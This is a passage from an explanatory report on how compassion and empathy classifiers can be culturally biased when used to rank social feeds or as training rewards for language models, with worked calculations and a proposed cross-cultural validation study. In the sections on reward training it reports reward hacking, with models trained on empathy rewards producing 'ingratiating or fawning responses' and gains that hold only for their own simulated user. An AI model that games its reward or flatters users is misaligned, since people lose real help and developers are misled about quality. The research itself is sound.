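If enough German writers did this, the gap between the two countries' average scores would close. An auditor who saw only the scores might conclude that the classifier had become fairer, when the Germans had started writing like Americans. The same texts could later become training data, leaving a new classifier with fewer examples of the German convention to learn from.

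Writers can also adapt to a classifier's mistakes. If Stray and colleagues had kept the nuance score and a platform had adopted it, people could have gained readers by padding their comments. If a compassion classifier gave high scores to comments containing "I'm so sorry", adding the phrase to an insult would raise its rank.

Nobody has measured this kind of adaptation to a compassion ranking. Stray and colleagues changed what 9,386 people saw on platforms with far more users, so writers had no reason to change their style. The team expects adaptation to strengthen the benefits on a real platform, because politicians and journalists would gain by being more constructive. That is plausible for an American politician who gives up insults, but the same incentive would push a Persian speaker to replace "I hope this is your last sorrow" with a phrase the classifier recognizes, which is a loss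 if the original was already compassionate.

A live test may now be possible. AT Protocol's *MySky*, written by Stray, describes a Bluesky feed that had over 60,000 daily users in September 2026. By default, the feed gives equal weight to a post's predicted engagement and its constructiveness, which covers qualities such as reasoned argument, curiosity and respect. People who post on Bluesky therefore have at least a small incentive to score well. Researchers could check whether posts change in style, and whether they change more among people whose usual style scores badly.

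### Compared with ranking by engagement

A platform that rejects compassion scores still has to put posts in some order. In *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026), the developers of MySky argue that no algorithm is free of values. Feeds optimized for engagement can amplify outrage and falsehoods, while purely chronological feeds favour whoever posts most often. On this view, critics of a compassion ranking have to show that it is worse than the ranking it would replace, not only that it is biased.

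Engagement could easily be culturally biased. On a network where most people speak English, few users can understand a Persian condolence, so it will probably get few likes however caring it is. This is an argument rather than a finding. *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (Bonk, 2026) reports a partisan skew in X's ranking, but a difference between parties isn't evidence of how the ranking affects posts in different languages or dialects.

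The outcome depends on whether the two biases point in the same direction. Suppose that the compassion score is biased against group B by 0.5 standard deviations, as before, and that a platform averages it with an engagement score that also has a standard deviation of 1. If the two scores are otherwise unrelated within each group, the platform selects A's and B's posts for the top 10 percent at these relative rates:

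| Bias in the engagement score | Engagement alone | Equal mix of engagement and compassion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 against B | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 in favour of B | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The middle row is the least intuitive, because mixing two scores with the same bias produces a more lopsided result than using either alone. Averaging cancels much of the variation between individual posts but none of the shared bias. In the bottom row, adding a biased compassion score makes the feed fairer. To tell which row describes a real platform, both biases have to be measured on the same posts.

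This calculation leaves out an advantage of engagement ranking. Platforms usually predict engagement separately for each user, so someone who often likes Persian condolences will see more of them, although this can't help much with posts that haven't been shown to the right readers. Jigsaw's compassion score is the same for every reader. If it undervalues the Persian message, a feed ranked by that score will place the message lower even for a Persian speaker who would have found it comforting.

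Another algorithm that Stray and colleagues tested, "Diverse Approval", used a language model to rate from 1 to 5 how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican and an average Democrat would each find a post, then took the lower of the two ratings. A platform could do the same with German and American readers. This would stop one group's ratings from outweighing the other's, but it would favour posts that both groups find acceptable over posts that only one group finds deeply compassionate. It would also depend on how well the model predicts each group's ratings, which Stray and colleagues didn't systematically check. Diverse Approval had no significant effect on polarization, and people whose feeds used it spent half a minute less a day on X.

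A simpler response is to give readers control. MySky lets users change the weights, and *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes an earlier system that let people re-rank their feeds by 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness. Lowering the weight on constructiveness reduces the effect of any bias in that score, along with any benefit the score brings, but it doesn't change which posts the classifier rates as constructive.

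The definition behind the score therefore still matters. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) explains that posts on MySky can count as constructive even if they are angry or express strong disagreement. This definition suits communities with blunt manners better than one based on politeness, provided the classifier can recognize constructive anger in their dialect. MySky's developers also plan to let users describe the feed they want in their own words. A Persian speaker could then ask for condolences that follow Persian custom, although the result would depend on how well the underlying language model can recognize that custom.

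## What happens when language models are trained on virtue scores

A language model trained to raise a compassion score can write new messages, including ones no person would send, whereas a feed ranked by that score can only promote existing messages. The systems researchers have described in most detail use empathy scores, which overlap with compassion scores but also cover understanding and sometimes practical help.

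### How a score becomes a reward

Engineers train a model on a score by repeating a short cycle thousands of times. The model writes a reply, drawing each word from a set of probabilities. A classifier scores the finished reply, and this score is the reward. The training software compares the reward with a baseline, such as the average of recent rewards. If the reward is higher than the baseline, the software adjusts the model so that the same words become slightly more probable in that context. If it is lower, they become slightly less probable. In the simplest version, each adjustment reduces this quantity:

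loss = −(reward − baseline) × log(probability of the reply)

Any classifier can supply the reward. *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation* (2025) used a ready-made empathy classifier for one of the five parts of its reward, with a weight of 0.7 out of a total of 4.8. *Empathy-R1* (2025) trained a new scorer to tell empathetic answers from others.

Suppose a model responds to news of a death with "I am so sorry for your loss" half the time and "I hope this is your last sorrow" the other half, and a classifier scores them 0.9 and 0.6. The average reward is 0.75. Each time the model writes the first reply, training makes that reply more probable because its reward is 0.15 above average, and each time it writes the second, training makes that one less probable because its reward is 0.15 below. If nothing else intervened, the model would eventually stop writing the second reply.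 A gap of 0.03 between the scores would have the same result, but more slowly.

Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour. The best balance between reward and penalty then follows a simple rule, in which β (beta) is the strength of the penalty:

new probability ∝ original probability × e^(reward / β)

With β = 0.1, the gap of 0.3 multiplies the odds by e³, or about 20, so the even split becomes 95 to 5. A ranked feed would still show the wish further down the page, but users of this chatbot would rarely see it.

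Training also changes the replies the classifier has to score. *Echo-N1* (2025) describes an empathy reward model that agreed with human preferences 93 percent of the time on conversations from the annotators who supplied its training data. It agreed 69 percent of the time when a different language model wrote the replies, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The reward probably becomes less reliable as training moves a chatbot away from the kind of reply the annotators saw. Any kind of reply that the classifier overrates earns a high reward and becomes more common. Engineers call it reward hacking when the score rises without an improvement in the quality it is supposed to measure.

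### Chatbots rewarded for empathy

*Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes PARTNER, an early system of this kind trained on English posts from TalkLife, a peer-support website. PARTNER edits a volunteer's reply to someone in distress by adding or replacing sentences. EPITOME scores the reply on three empathy scales, for a total between 0 and 6, and PARTNER's main reward is the change in that total.

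Sharma and colleagues saw that a system could "solve" this task by giving everyone the same sympathetic sentence, so they also rewarded fluent English, sentences that fit together and replies specific to the post. To give the system a head start, they deleted the most empathetic sentences from empathetic replies and taught it to put them back.

PARTNER's rewrites raised the EPITOME score by 1.64 points on average, compared with 1.21 for the best competing system. The EPITOME classifier also supplied the training reward, so a rise was to be expected. Better evidence comes from experts in clinical psychology, who preferred PARTNER's rewrites to those of the competing systems for empathy, specificity and fluency.

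The fluency reward may also carry a cultural bias. It is the inverse of perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to GPT-2, an older English language model, and it is multiplied by 10 in the total reward. PARTNER's rewrites had a perplexity of about 7.4, which adds 1.36 points. If a less familiar phrase raised the perplexity to 10, the reply would lose 0.36 points, more than a third of an EPITOME grade. A translated Persian condolence could therefore lose reward even if the empathy classifier scored it fairly.

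In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) replaced the classifier with a simulated user. The language model DeepSeek-V3 plays a person with a personality, a problem and a hidden wish, such as wanting someone to listen. After each reply from the model being trained, DeepSeek-V3 updates the person's emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100. The reward is the final score divided by 100. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, on 500 such scenarios and tested it on 100 others.

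The model's average score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model. The share of conversations that ended with the simulated user in a very bad mood fell from 76 to 9 percent. During training, the model praised users more and showed what the researchers call deep empathy more often. Some scenarios rewarded agreement directly. In 66 of the 500, the user wanted to hear that they were not at fault, although in another 66 the user wanted a critical analysis of what had gone wrong.

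The simulated user also supplied the test score, so the score's value depends on how realistic that user is. *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the simulated user, reports a correlation of 0.82 between its emotion scores and a standard questionnaire about relationships. But DeepSeek-V3 filled in the questionnaire after reading the simulated user's thoughts, which by default it had also produced. The correlation shows that the model is consistent, but it is not evidence that a mourner in Tehran or Berlin would feel better.

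The RLVER paper prints its prompts in English, with a sample character named Li Jiajun, and does not break down its main results by language or culture. However, one of its experiments suggests how culture could matter. The researchers built a second simulated user who revealed less about feelings and needs and was harder to please. The model trained with the more open user scored 79.2 with that user but 59.6 with the reserved one. The model trained with the reserved user scored even lower with the reserved user, at 44.7. If people in some cultures tell a chatbot less about their feelings, a model trained on expressive users may comfort them less well, and making the simulated users more reserved may not fix it.

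### Do the gains carry over to another test?

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PERM*, compared several of these rewards on one benchmark, EQ-Bench3, in which a language model judges emotional intelligence. For their own reward, PERM, a language model scores how well the chatbot understood the person, how well it expressed that understanding and how the person would probably receive the reply. PERM combines the three scores using their harmonic mean, which is low if any of them is low. Scores of 1, 1 and 0.2 have an ordinary average of 0.73 but a harmonic mean of 0.43. A separate penalty lowers the reward for replies that are repetitive, unclear or flattering.

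| Reward used in training | Warmth (0 to 20) | Overall score (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 10.4 | 60.1 |
| PARTNER's type of classifier | 11.2 | 59.7 |
| RLVER's simulated user | 11.5 | 61.8 |
| A general reward model | 11.6 | 62.3 |
| PERM | 12.7 | 66.6 |
| PERM without the quality penalty | 13.1 | 64.9 |

RLVER raised its model's score by 66 points on its own simulated user but by less than 2 points in the PERM team's evaluation. The two scales aren't equivalent, and that team had an interest in its own method doing well, but a difference this large suggests that much of RLVER's gain was specific to its simulated user. The classifier reward made replies warmer without improving them overall.

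The last two rows show the clearest sign of reward hacking. Without the quality penalty, warmth rose but the overall score fell, so a developer who measured only warmth would have chosen the worse model. The researchers describe "ingratiating or fawning responses" that did not solve the person's problem.

When 68 participants judged replies for empathy, they preferred PERM's to those of the model trained on a general reward model in 67 percent of comparisons on the benchmark's difficult scenarios. Their preferences were evenly split on everyday conversations. The paper's examples are in English, and the study did not compare cultures.

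The scoring rules behind these systems reflect ideas about good manners that may not apply everywhere. PERM's rules give low marks to formulaic replies such as "I feel you". RLVER's evaluation criteria give stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" the lowest mark for empathic depth, and *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also treats formulaic empathy as a fault. Penalizing formulas is sensible when a chatbot keeps repeating itself, but many condolences are formulas, including "I hope this is your last sorrow." A chatbot trained under such rules might replace that phrase with an analysis of the mourner's feelings. To earn top marks for understanding under PERM's rules, it would have to connect the event to the person's identity, values or needs, such as autonomy. Some mourners could find this intrusive.

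Some newer systems vary the standard they apply to replies. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* describes a system called CARE that changes the weights on three kinds of empathy (understanding, emotional validation and help with what to do next) as a conversation develops. *MICA* (2026) scores a user's unmet needs for three similar kinds of empathy and rewards each reply for bringing the scores closer to zero. If a reply changes the scores from (3, 4, 0) to (3, 0, 0), their distance from zero falls from 5 to 3, so the reply gets credit for an improvement of 2. Either system could in principle use different priorities for a German mourner and an American one, but someone would first have to find out what those priorities are.

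### A reward that lowers another culture's value

A small calculation shows how training can raise a score while making replies worse for some of their readers. Describe each reply by two features, how far it names the suffering (x₁) and how much cheerful reassurance it offers (x₂). Suppose the reward follows one culture's taste, and readers in another culture value the same features differently:

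reward = w·x = 0.3x₁ + 0.9x₂

other culture's value = b·x = 0.9x₁ − 0.4x₂

The weights are invented. The direction that raises the reward fastest is w itself, so a step of length 1 changes the features by w/|w|, where |w| = √(0.3² + 0.9²) ≈ 0.95. That step adds 0.32 to x₁ and 0.95 to x₂. The two results are:

change in reward = w·w/|w| = |w| ≈ 0.95

change in the other culture's value = b·w/|w| = (0.27 − 0.36)/0.95 ≈ −0.09

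People in both cultures like replies that name the suffering, and the training step makes replies do this more. The other culture's value still falls because the reward gives three times as much weight to reassurance, so most of the step increases reassurance, which lowers that value. Ten such steps would raise the reward by 9.5 and lower the other culture's value by 0.9, if the linear formulas still held over that range.

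A check on messages written by people could miss the problem. Suppose reassurance and naming the suffering vary equally among those messages and have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because people who write longer condolences include more of everything. The reward and the other culture's value then have a correlation of 0.30, so a feed ranked by this reward would, on average, select messages that people in the other culture like slightly more than usual. A model trained on the same messages may at first increase both features together, as human writers do. But the reward doesn't require this, and once the model can add reassurance without naming the suffering, it can write replies that score very well but that people in the other culture dislike.

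The conflict here is only partial, so a developer can improve both cultures' results by adding their formulas together and training on the sum. A step of the same length then raises the original reward by 0.62 and the other culture's value by 0.68. The first culture gets about two thirds of the improvement it could have had. To do this, the developer must know b, which requires judgements from people in the other culture.

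Real rewards may instead favor acknowledging suffering over offering reassurance. In one of PARTNER's examples, the original reply begins "Don't worry!" and the edited version drops this and calls the person's illness scary. Since Germans tend to prefer sympathy cards that acknowledge pain, an EPITOME reward could suit German readers better than some American readers.

### Dialect in general reward models

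The best evidence on dialect comes from general reward models, which score replies mainly for helpfulness and safety rather than compassion. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 of these models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. They converted the texts into African American Language (AAL) using software that applies grammar and spelling rules, then checked how often each model scored the better reply higher.

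When the text was converted to African American Language (AAL), accuracy fell for all 17 reward models, from an average of about 78 percent to 74 percent. The fall was statistically significant for 12 of them. In training, the reward would favour the worse reply in about 26 percent of AAL pairs instead of 22 percent. These figures assume that the better reply is still better after conversion.

In one error involving compassion, a user asks where to have a sick dog put down. One reward model scored a reply that offered emotional support and suggested talking to a vet above a refusal to help when the replies were in mainstream English, but scored the refusal higher when they were in African American Language (AAL). Mire and colleagues chose this example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

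Researchers have also compared the scores of equivalent texts in the two dialects. The table gives the gap as an effect size, d, which is positive when mainstream English scored higher.

| Test | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mire and colleagues, machine-converted pairs | Mainstream chatbot texts and AAL versions made by software | d from 0.44 to 1.03; mainstream scored higher with all 17 models |
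| Mire and colleagues, human-written pairs | Mostly AAL tweets and mainstream rewrites by people | d from −0.65 to 0.34; mainstream scored higher with six models, AAL with nine, no clear gap with two |
| Yang | Reasoning problems in both dialects, with the same answer | Direction changed with the task; d never beyond 0.25 either way |

Taken alone, the first row suggests that reward models are strongly biased against AAL, but the second row shows no consistent direction. The difference may be partly due to which version is the rewrite. In the machine-converted pairs, software produced the AAL from mainstream text. AAL-speaking linguistics students had rated text from the spelling rules only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so the models may have penalised awkward writing as well as dialect. In the human-written pairs, the mainstream version is a rewrite of an AAL tweet, so any penalty for awkwardness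 would count against mainstream English.

The average effect is 0.68 in the machine-converted pairs and −0.07 in the human-written ones. The texts also differ in other ways, so the midpoint isn't a reliable estimate of the true dialect bias. A reward model normally scores a reply to a prompt, but Mire and colleagues had no prompts for the tweets, so they left the prompt blank. They acknowledge that the effect of this on the scores is unknown. A fair test would need AAL speakers to write both the prompts and the replies.

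Yang instead changed the dialect of the question and kept the answer the same. Across ten reward models, answers to algorithm problems scored higher when the question was in mainstream English, answers to logic and planning problems scored higher when it was in AAL, and mathematics showed no significant gap. Every model favoured mainstream English on some tasks and AAL on others. For one family of models, further training to follow instructions reversed the average gap, from 0.41 points in favour of mainstream English to 0.19 in favour of AAL.

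Gaps of this kind may do little harm in training. If an AAL question lowers the score of every possible reply by 0.1, the best reply still scores highest, and training still favours it. A constant penalty does more harm in ranking, where it pushes posts down the page. In training, a penalty on the dialect of the *reply* is more serious, because the model can avoid it by changing dialect. If a warm AAL reply deserves 0.70 but scores 0.60 because of its dialect, training will favour a less warm mainstream reply that scores 0.65.

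Mire and colleagues found this pattern in their machine-converted texts, where all 17 models scored mainstream replies higher than AAL ones even when the prompt was in AAL, with effects from 0.34 to 0.85. Not every AAL speaker would object. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated an AAL chatbot as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one using standard English. But a developer should ask AAL speakers what they prefer, rather than let a side effect of the reward determine which variety the model uses.

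### One classifier at every stage

Before developers rewarded empathy, they used toxicity scores to clean up language models, and the history of Perspective API shows how one classifier's errors can spread. Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that used or studied it. They set aside 18 critiques and sorted the other 223 by use:

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| A system to compare other classifiers with | 83 |
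| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discussion in social science | 50 |
| Filtering the text used to train language models | 29 |

If 2 percent of a training collection is in AAL, and a filter wrongly removes 40 percent of that text but only 10 percent of the rest, AAL's share falls to 1.3 percent. Perspective flagged harmless AAL disproportionately often. According to a 2021 paper by Xu and colleagues, cited by Hartmann and colleagues, filtering with such a tool leaves less AAL and less text about minority groups, and models trained on what remains become worse at understanding and producing that language. Perspective's errors also differed between languages. In one test, it gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97, so a filter with a single cut-off between those scores would have kept the Hindi abuse.

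Evaluating a model with the same classifier can make this damage look like progress. A model trained on less AAL will write less of it, so Perspective will have fewer harmless AAL sentences to flag. The model's toxicity score will then improve even if it has become no more polite. Researchers also used Perspective's scores as training labels for new toxicity classifiers, then tested those classifiers against Perspective. A new classifier would therefore score lower if it corrected Perspective's mistakes.

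Empathy research has a smaller example of the same arrangement. Sharma and colleagues used their EPITOME classifier to label 3.33 million exchanges and select the empathetic sentences for PARTNER's initial training. They then used the same classifier for the reward and the main automatic test. If the classifier undervalued condolences phrased as wishes, PARTNER would learn to replace them, and the test would score every replacement as an improvement. The clinical experts could have noticed the error only if they were familiar with this way of offering condolences.

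## How to test and correct a compassion classifier across cultures

Readers who know Persian condolences could notice that a classifier scores them too low, but researchers need a measurement to find out by how much. The usual tests of measurement invariance and differential item functioning (DIF) require answers to several questions about each text, and a compassion classifier gives only one score. Researchers can get those answers by asking people in each culture to rate the texts on several aspects of compassion. They can then check whether texts with equal ratings get equal classifier scores.

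Nobody seems to have published an invariance or DIF test of a classifier for compassion or a related virtue. Searches of a large preprint archive found none for empathy, compassion or politeness. The searches didn't include respect classifiers by name, and the archive doesn't cover every journal, so a test may exist.

The closest studies compare social groups but don't test the classifier on different cultures. *Quantitative Assessment of Intersectional Empathetic Bias and Understanding* (2024) used EPITOME scores, among other measures, to compare language models' responses across combinations of social groups. The scores varied much less between groups than between models and prompts. Because the study didn't test EPITOME itself, the responses may have been equally empathetic, or the classifier may have missed a difference.

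*Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (2026) has a more useful design. An automated judge gave chatbots lower scores when they talked to a more varied set of simulated help seekers, some of them negative or resistant. To check whether the judge was marking the chatbots down for the seekers' behaviour, two graduate students in clinical psychology rated 60 of the dialogues with the same rubric. Their scores fell on all five skills, and on four of them fell further than the judge's. So the chatbots really did worse, and the judge mostly understated the drop. A cross-cultural test could likewise compare the gap between cultures in the classifier's scores with the gap in human ratings.

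### Machine-learning measurement bias

Tay, Woo and colleagues (2022), in *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine-Learning Measurement Bias*, extended psychologists' idea of measurement bias to models that learn from labelled data. They wrote about models that infer a person's traits from sources such as social media posts or video interviews, but the reasoning also applies to models that score texts. The "ground truth" is the measurement that a model learned to predict, such as annotators' labels. A model has measurement bias if it gives different scores to two groups with the same ground truth, or if it predicts the ground truth more accurately in one group.

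This definition replaces the unobservable construct with something researchers can observe, which makes the test possible but also weakens it. If the labels undervalue Persian condolences and a classifier copies the labels perfectly, the classifier passes. Tay and colleagues therefore want researchers to test the labels for bias before they test the model. They describe four ways to test the model:

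| What researchers compare | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Scores of texts with the same label, one level at a time | Needs many texts at every level |
| Average and spread of scores, in groups matched on their labels | Opposite errors can cancel out in the average |
| Accuracy in each group | Depends on how varied each group's texts are |
| The line relating labels to scores in each group | Unequal group sizes and averages can distort the result |

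A classifier that works identically in two languages can still be less accurate in one, because accuracy depends partly on how much compassion varies among the texts. Suppose the classifier's score rises by 0.80 per unit of compassion in both languages, with random scatter of 0.15. If compassion has a standard deviation of 0.2 among the English texts, scores and compassion correlate at 0.73. If the standard deviation is only 0.1 among the Persian texts, the correlation there is 0.47. A researcher who compared the two correlations would report a bias that doesn't exist.

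Tay and colleagues also trace bias to its source through a chain of stages, each of which can pass errors on to the next. For a compassion classifier, the chain might look like this:

- *Labels.* Annotators recognize sympathy in "I am so sorry" more readily than in a wish.
- *Platform.* Persian speakers may offer condolences mostly in private, so public comments contain little of their compassion.
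- *Expression.* Equally caring people use different words.
- *Features.* The software that turns text into numbers handles Persian less well, or a translation system removes warmth before the classifier sees the text.
- *Training.* The model learns to rely on different clues, or to weight them differently, for each group.

One suggested remedy for a biased behaviour is to leave it out of the model. That could work for smiling in a video interview, where other evidence remains, but a developer who removed wishes from condolences because the classifier misjudges them would remove much of what makes the Persian message compassionate. Researchers can still remove the wishes temporarily to diagnose the bias. If the gap in scores between the languages disappears when they rescore the texts without the wishes, the wishes are its source.

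### A study that a small team could run

The study needs texts that people in each culture wrote themselves, because translations lose tone. A team might collect 300 messages from English speakers and 300 from Persian speakers, responding to the same situations, such as a death, an illness or a lost job. Some messages should be cold or perfunctory, so that the team can see how the classifier's scores change with the amount of compassion in a text.

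Ten local annotators then rate each text in its original language, without seeing the classifier's score. Drawing on the elements in compassion questionnaires, they could rate how far the writer

- recognizes the person's suffering
- feels for the person
- wants to ease the suffering
- stays with the difficult feeling instead of hurrying past it.

Four ratings are better than three because a one-factor model with three ratings reproduces the correlations within a group exactly, so there is no way to see whether the model is wrong. People from both cultures should help choose the statements, since the test can't detect an aspect of compassion that the statements leave out.

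If the agreement of 0.44 in the bridging dataset is a fair guide to the reliability of one annotator, an average over three annotators would have a reliability of about 0.70, and an average over ten about 0.89. Using ten would also be affordable. At the bridging project's fastest rate of 40 posts an hour and its top pay of $18 an hour, the 3,000 judgements for one language would take 75 hours and cost $1,350, excluding training and management.

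The team should also decide in advance what result would count against the classifier. Sühr and colleagues quote the psychologist Paul Meehl, who wanted theories "subjected to grave danger" by tests they could fail. A study that only reports a correlation between scores and ratings in each language is a very weak test of whether the scores are comparable.

The analysis has two steps, and *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence* recommends both for AI-assisted measurement. The team first treats the four ratings like questionnaire items and tests whether they are invariant between the two languages. If one rating has a different intercept in Persian, partial invariance may be enough. If the four ratings don't form the same pattern in both languages, the team should stop, because it has no single quality on which to match the texts.

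If the ratings pass, the team combines them into one rated level, R, from 0 to 1, and fits this regression:

score = b₀ + b₁(R − 0.5) + b₂G + b₃(R − 0.5)G + error

G is 0 for English texts and 1 for Persian texts. The coefficient b₁ is how much the English score rises when the rated level rises by one unit. The group effect, b₂, is how much higher or lower Persian texts score than English texts when both are rated 0.5. The interaction, b₃, is how much more or less steeply the Persian score rises than the English score.

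### What the results would mean

Suppose English scores rise from 0.26 to 0.74 as ratings go from 0.2 to 0.8, so b₀ is 0.50 and b₁ is 0.80. The table shows three invented results for Persian.

| Texts | Score at R = 0.2 | At R = 0.5 | At R = 0.8 | R needed to score 0.7 | Group effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.75 | – | – |
| Persian, constant penalty | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.90 | −0.12 | 0 |
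| Persian, weaker response | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0 | −0.40 |
| Persian, both problems | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | None | −0.15 | −0.30 |

The constant penalty is a difference in the intercept, and the weaker response is a difference in the loading. Average scores would not reveal the weaker response, because the classifier overrates the coldest Persian texts and underrates the warmest ones, and these errors cancel out in the average. When both problems are present, a Persian message with a perfect rating scores only 0.60.

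Subtracting 0.5 from R matters when there is an interaction, because otherwise the group effect would be the gap at R = 0. For the classifier with the weaker response, that gap is +0.20, and a careless reader would conclude that the classifier favours Persian.

The interaction is also much harder to estimate. If scores scatter around each line by 0.15 and ratings have a standard deviation of 0.2, then 300 texts per language give a 95 percent interval of about ±0.024 for the group effect and ±0.12 for the interaction. Estimating the interaction as precisely as the group effect would take 25 times as many texts. A small study that finds no significant interaction is therefore weak evidence that there is none. It is better to set the largest tolerable difference in advance and pass the classifier only if the whole interval lies within that limit. This also guards against treating a trivial difference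 as important because a huge sample made it statistically significant, a mistake Tay and colleagues mention.

Noise in the ratings can create a false group effect. Suppose the Persian texts are 0.2 less compassionate on average and the classifier is perfectly fair. With three annotators per text, the regression would still show a penalty of about 0.05 against Persian, and with ten annotators about 0.02. This happens because a high rating is more likely to be partly luck in the less compassionate group. Johnson and McCaffrey (2023), in *Evaluating Fairness of Automated Scoring in Educational Measurement*, address this by defining fairness against a "true score", the average rating that all possible raters would give. Researchers can estimate how noisy single ratings are if at least two raters score some of the texts. A team could also add the classifier's score to the factor model as a fifth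 measure alongside the four human ratings, and test whether its loading and intercept are equal in both languages.

Johnson and McCaffrey consider two definitions of fairness reasonable for automated scoring. The first, "separation", is measurement invariance with the true score in place of the construct, and the regression above tests it. The second, "sufficiency", requires that texts with the same automated score have the same distribution of true scores, whatever the writer's group. Researchers can test it by regressing the rating on the score instead. Separation should matter more to a platform that must treat writers equally, and sufficiency to a reader who relies on the label "compassionate". Johnson and McCaffrey reject a third definition, equal average scores for every group, because it would penalize a group that really had more of the quality.

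### When there is no common yardstick

The regression assumes that a rating of 0.6 means the same to Persian and American annotators. In Johnson and McCaffrey's setting, raters are assigned at random, so no group of test-takers gets systematically stricter raters. Random assignment is impossible here because most American annotators can't read Persian. Each culture's texts get their own raters, so you can't tell from the ratings alone whether a text is more compassionate or its annotator is more generous.

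The invented classifier with the constant penalty gives an English text rated 0.60 a score of 0.58 and a Persian text rated 0.60 a score of 0.46. The classifier may be taking 0.12 off Persian texts, or it may be fair and Persian annotators may rate everything 0.15 too high. In the second case, the Persian text's level on the American scale would be 0.45, and a fair classifier would also give it 0.46. The two explanations fit every text equally well. The invariance test on the ratings can't distinguish them either, because it can miss a tendency to rate all four statements too high.

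Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, encountered a version of this problem when testing language models. They gave about 100 models arithmetic problems in 11 languages and general-knowledge questions in seven. A classical DIF test matches test-takers on ability, but here the same models took the test in each language, and the language affected how well they did. A model that gets fewer answers right in Swahili may be less able in Swahili, or the Swahili questions may be harder. Dhar and colleagues call matching on ability "ill-defined" in this situation.

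To work around this, they picked the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages, used these anchor questions to line up the difficulty scales, and tested the rest. On average, 48.3 percent of the remaining arithmetic problems and 31.8 percent of the general-knowledge questions were harder or easier than in English, after allowing for the overall difference between the languages. Across all the tested questions, the average shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points. The models were fairly small, with under 20 billion parameters, so more capable ones might be steadier. Still, translation can change how compassionate a condolence is, whereas it leaves the answer to an arithmetic problem the same.

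If translation made every question harder by the same amount, the anchors would shift too, and this workaround would attribute the whole change to the language. Dhar and colleagues also couldn't test discrimination, the counterpart of a loading, because it varied so much between languages that they had no stable anchors for it. For compassion, anchors are therefore likely to be more useful for finding a constant penalty than a weaker response.

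Several methods could give Persian and American annotators something in common, and each depends on an assumption that may fail.

**Shared anchor texts** are messages that both groups rate in careful translation, some originally written in English and some in Persian. If the Persian annotators rate them 0.15 higher, their more generous scoring explains the whole gap in the example. If the two groups' ratings match, the gap comes from the classifier. This comparison assumes that the messages are equally compassionate in both cultures, which may not hold. Readers could understand the American and German sympathy cards perfectly and still disagree about which were kinder.

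**Anchoring vignettes** are short descriptions of imaginary people. Survey researchers ask every respondent to rate them, then use the ratings to adjust for how each respondent uses the scale. A vignette might describe a man who hears that a colleague's father has died, visits with food and sits with him for an hour. If an American annotator rates the man 3 out of 5 and a condolence message 4, while a Persian annotator rates them 4 and 5, both place the message one point above the visit. Tone is less of a problem when translating vignettes than condolences, because vignettes describe actions in plain words. The method assumes that people apply the same standard to the vignettes as to the messages, and that both cultures find the visit equally compassionate. The second assumption may fail if one culture expects such visits and considers them merely normal.

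**Bilingual annotators.** One person who rates texts in both languages brings the same rating habits to both. But bilingual people may change their standards when they switch languages, and those who live abroad may have absorbed local ideas about sympathy. Their ratings are more trustworthy if they rank the Persian texts in the same order as people in Iran do and the English texts in the same order as Americans do. Even specialists can have trouble with translation. When Schmidmaier and colleagues translated their empathy questionnaire into Chinese, four bilingual specialists couldn't find a satisfactory wording for "emotionally intelligent", and a second panel had to settle it.

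Instead of rating messages on a numerical scale, annotators can pick the more compassionate of two, so differences in how they use the scale don't matter. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) found that people's ratings of the same text differed greatly in average and spread, but that they tended to agree on which of two responses to a question was more empathetic. Comparisons give a cleaner ranking within each language, but they don't connect an English ranking to a Persian one, because only bilingual people can compare messages across the two languages.

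Researchers can ask the people who receive the messages whether they felt supported. Feeling supported is closer to what most people want from compassion, and the answers don't depend on an outsider's idea of how sympathy should sound. The questionnaire that Schmidmaier and colleagues tested could be a starting point, but its items refer to a "system", so researchers would need to reword and retest it for messages from people. Differences in how people use the scale could also distort comparisons between cultures. For example, if Chinese participants avoid the bottom of the scale, a cold message might seem to do less harm in China.

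Using several of these methods together is safer because their assumptions differ. Suppose shared texts, vignettes and bilingual annotators give estimates of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.04 for the Persian annotators' extra generosity. The average, 0.04, explains about 0.03 of the 0.12 gap in scores, which leaves a penalty of about 0.09. If the estimates were 0.00, 0.15 and 0.30 instead, we wouldn't know whether the classifier is biased for or against Persian.

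### Choosing a correction

The right correction depends on the test result. In the table, "different order" means readers in the two cultures disagree about which messages are more compassionate.

| Correction | Constant penalty | Weaker response | Different order | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate cut-off for each language | Repairs it | Repairs it at the cut-off only | No | Software must identify the group |
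| Recalibrating the scores | Repairs it | Repairs it on average but magnifies noise | No | Rated texts in each language, again after every update |
| Retraining on local labels | Can repair it | Can repair it | Only if the labels stay separate by culture | Thousands of labels |
| A separate classifier for each culture | Only if the labels share a scale | Only if the labels share a scale | Yes, within each culture | Scores lose their common meaning |
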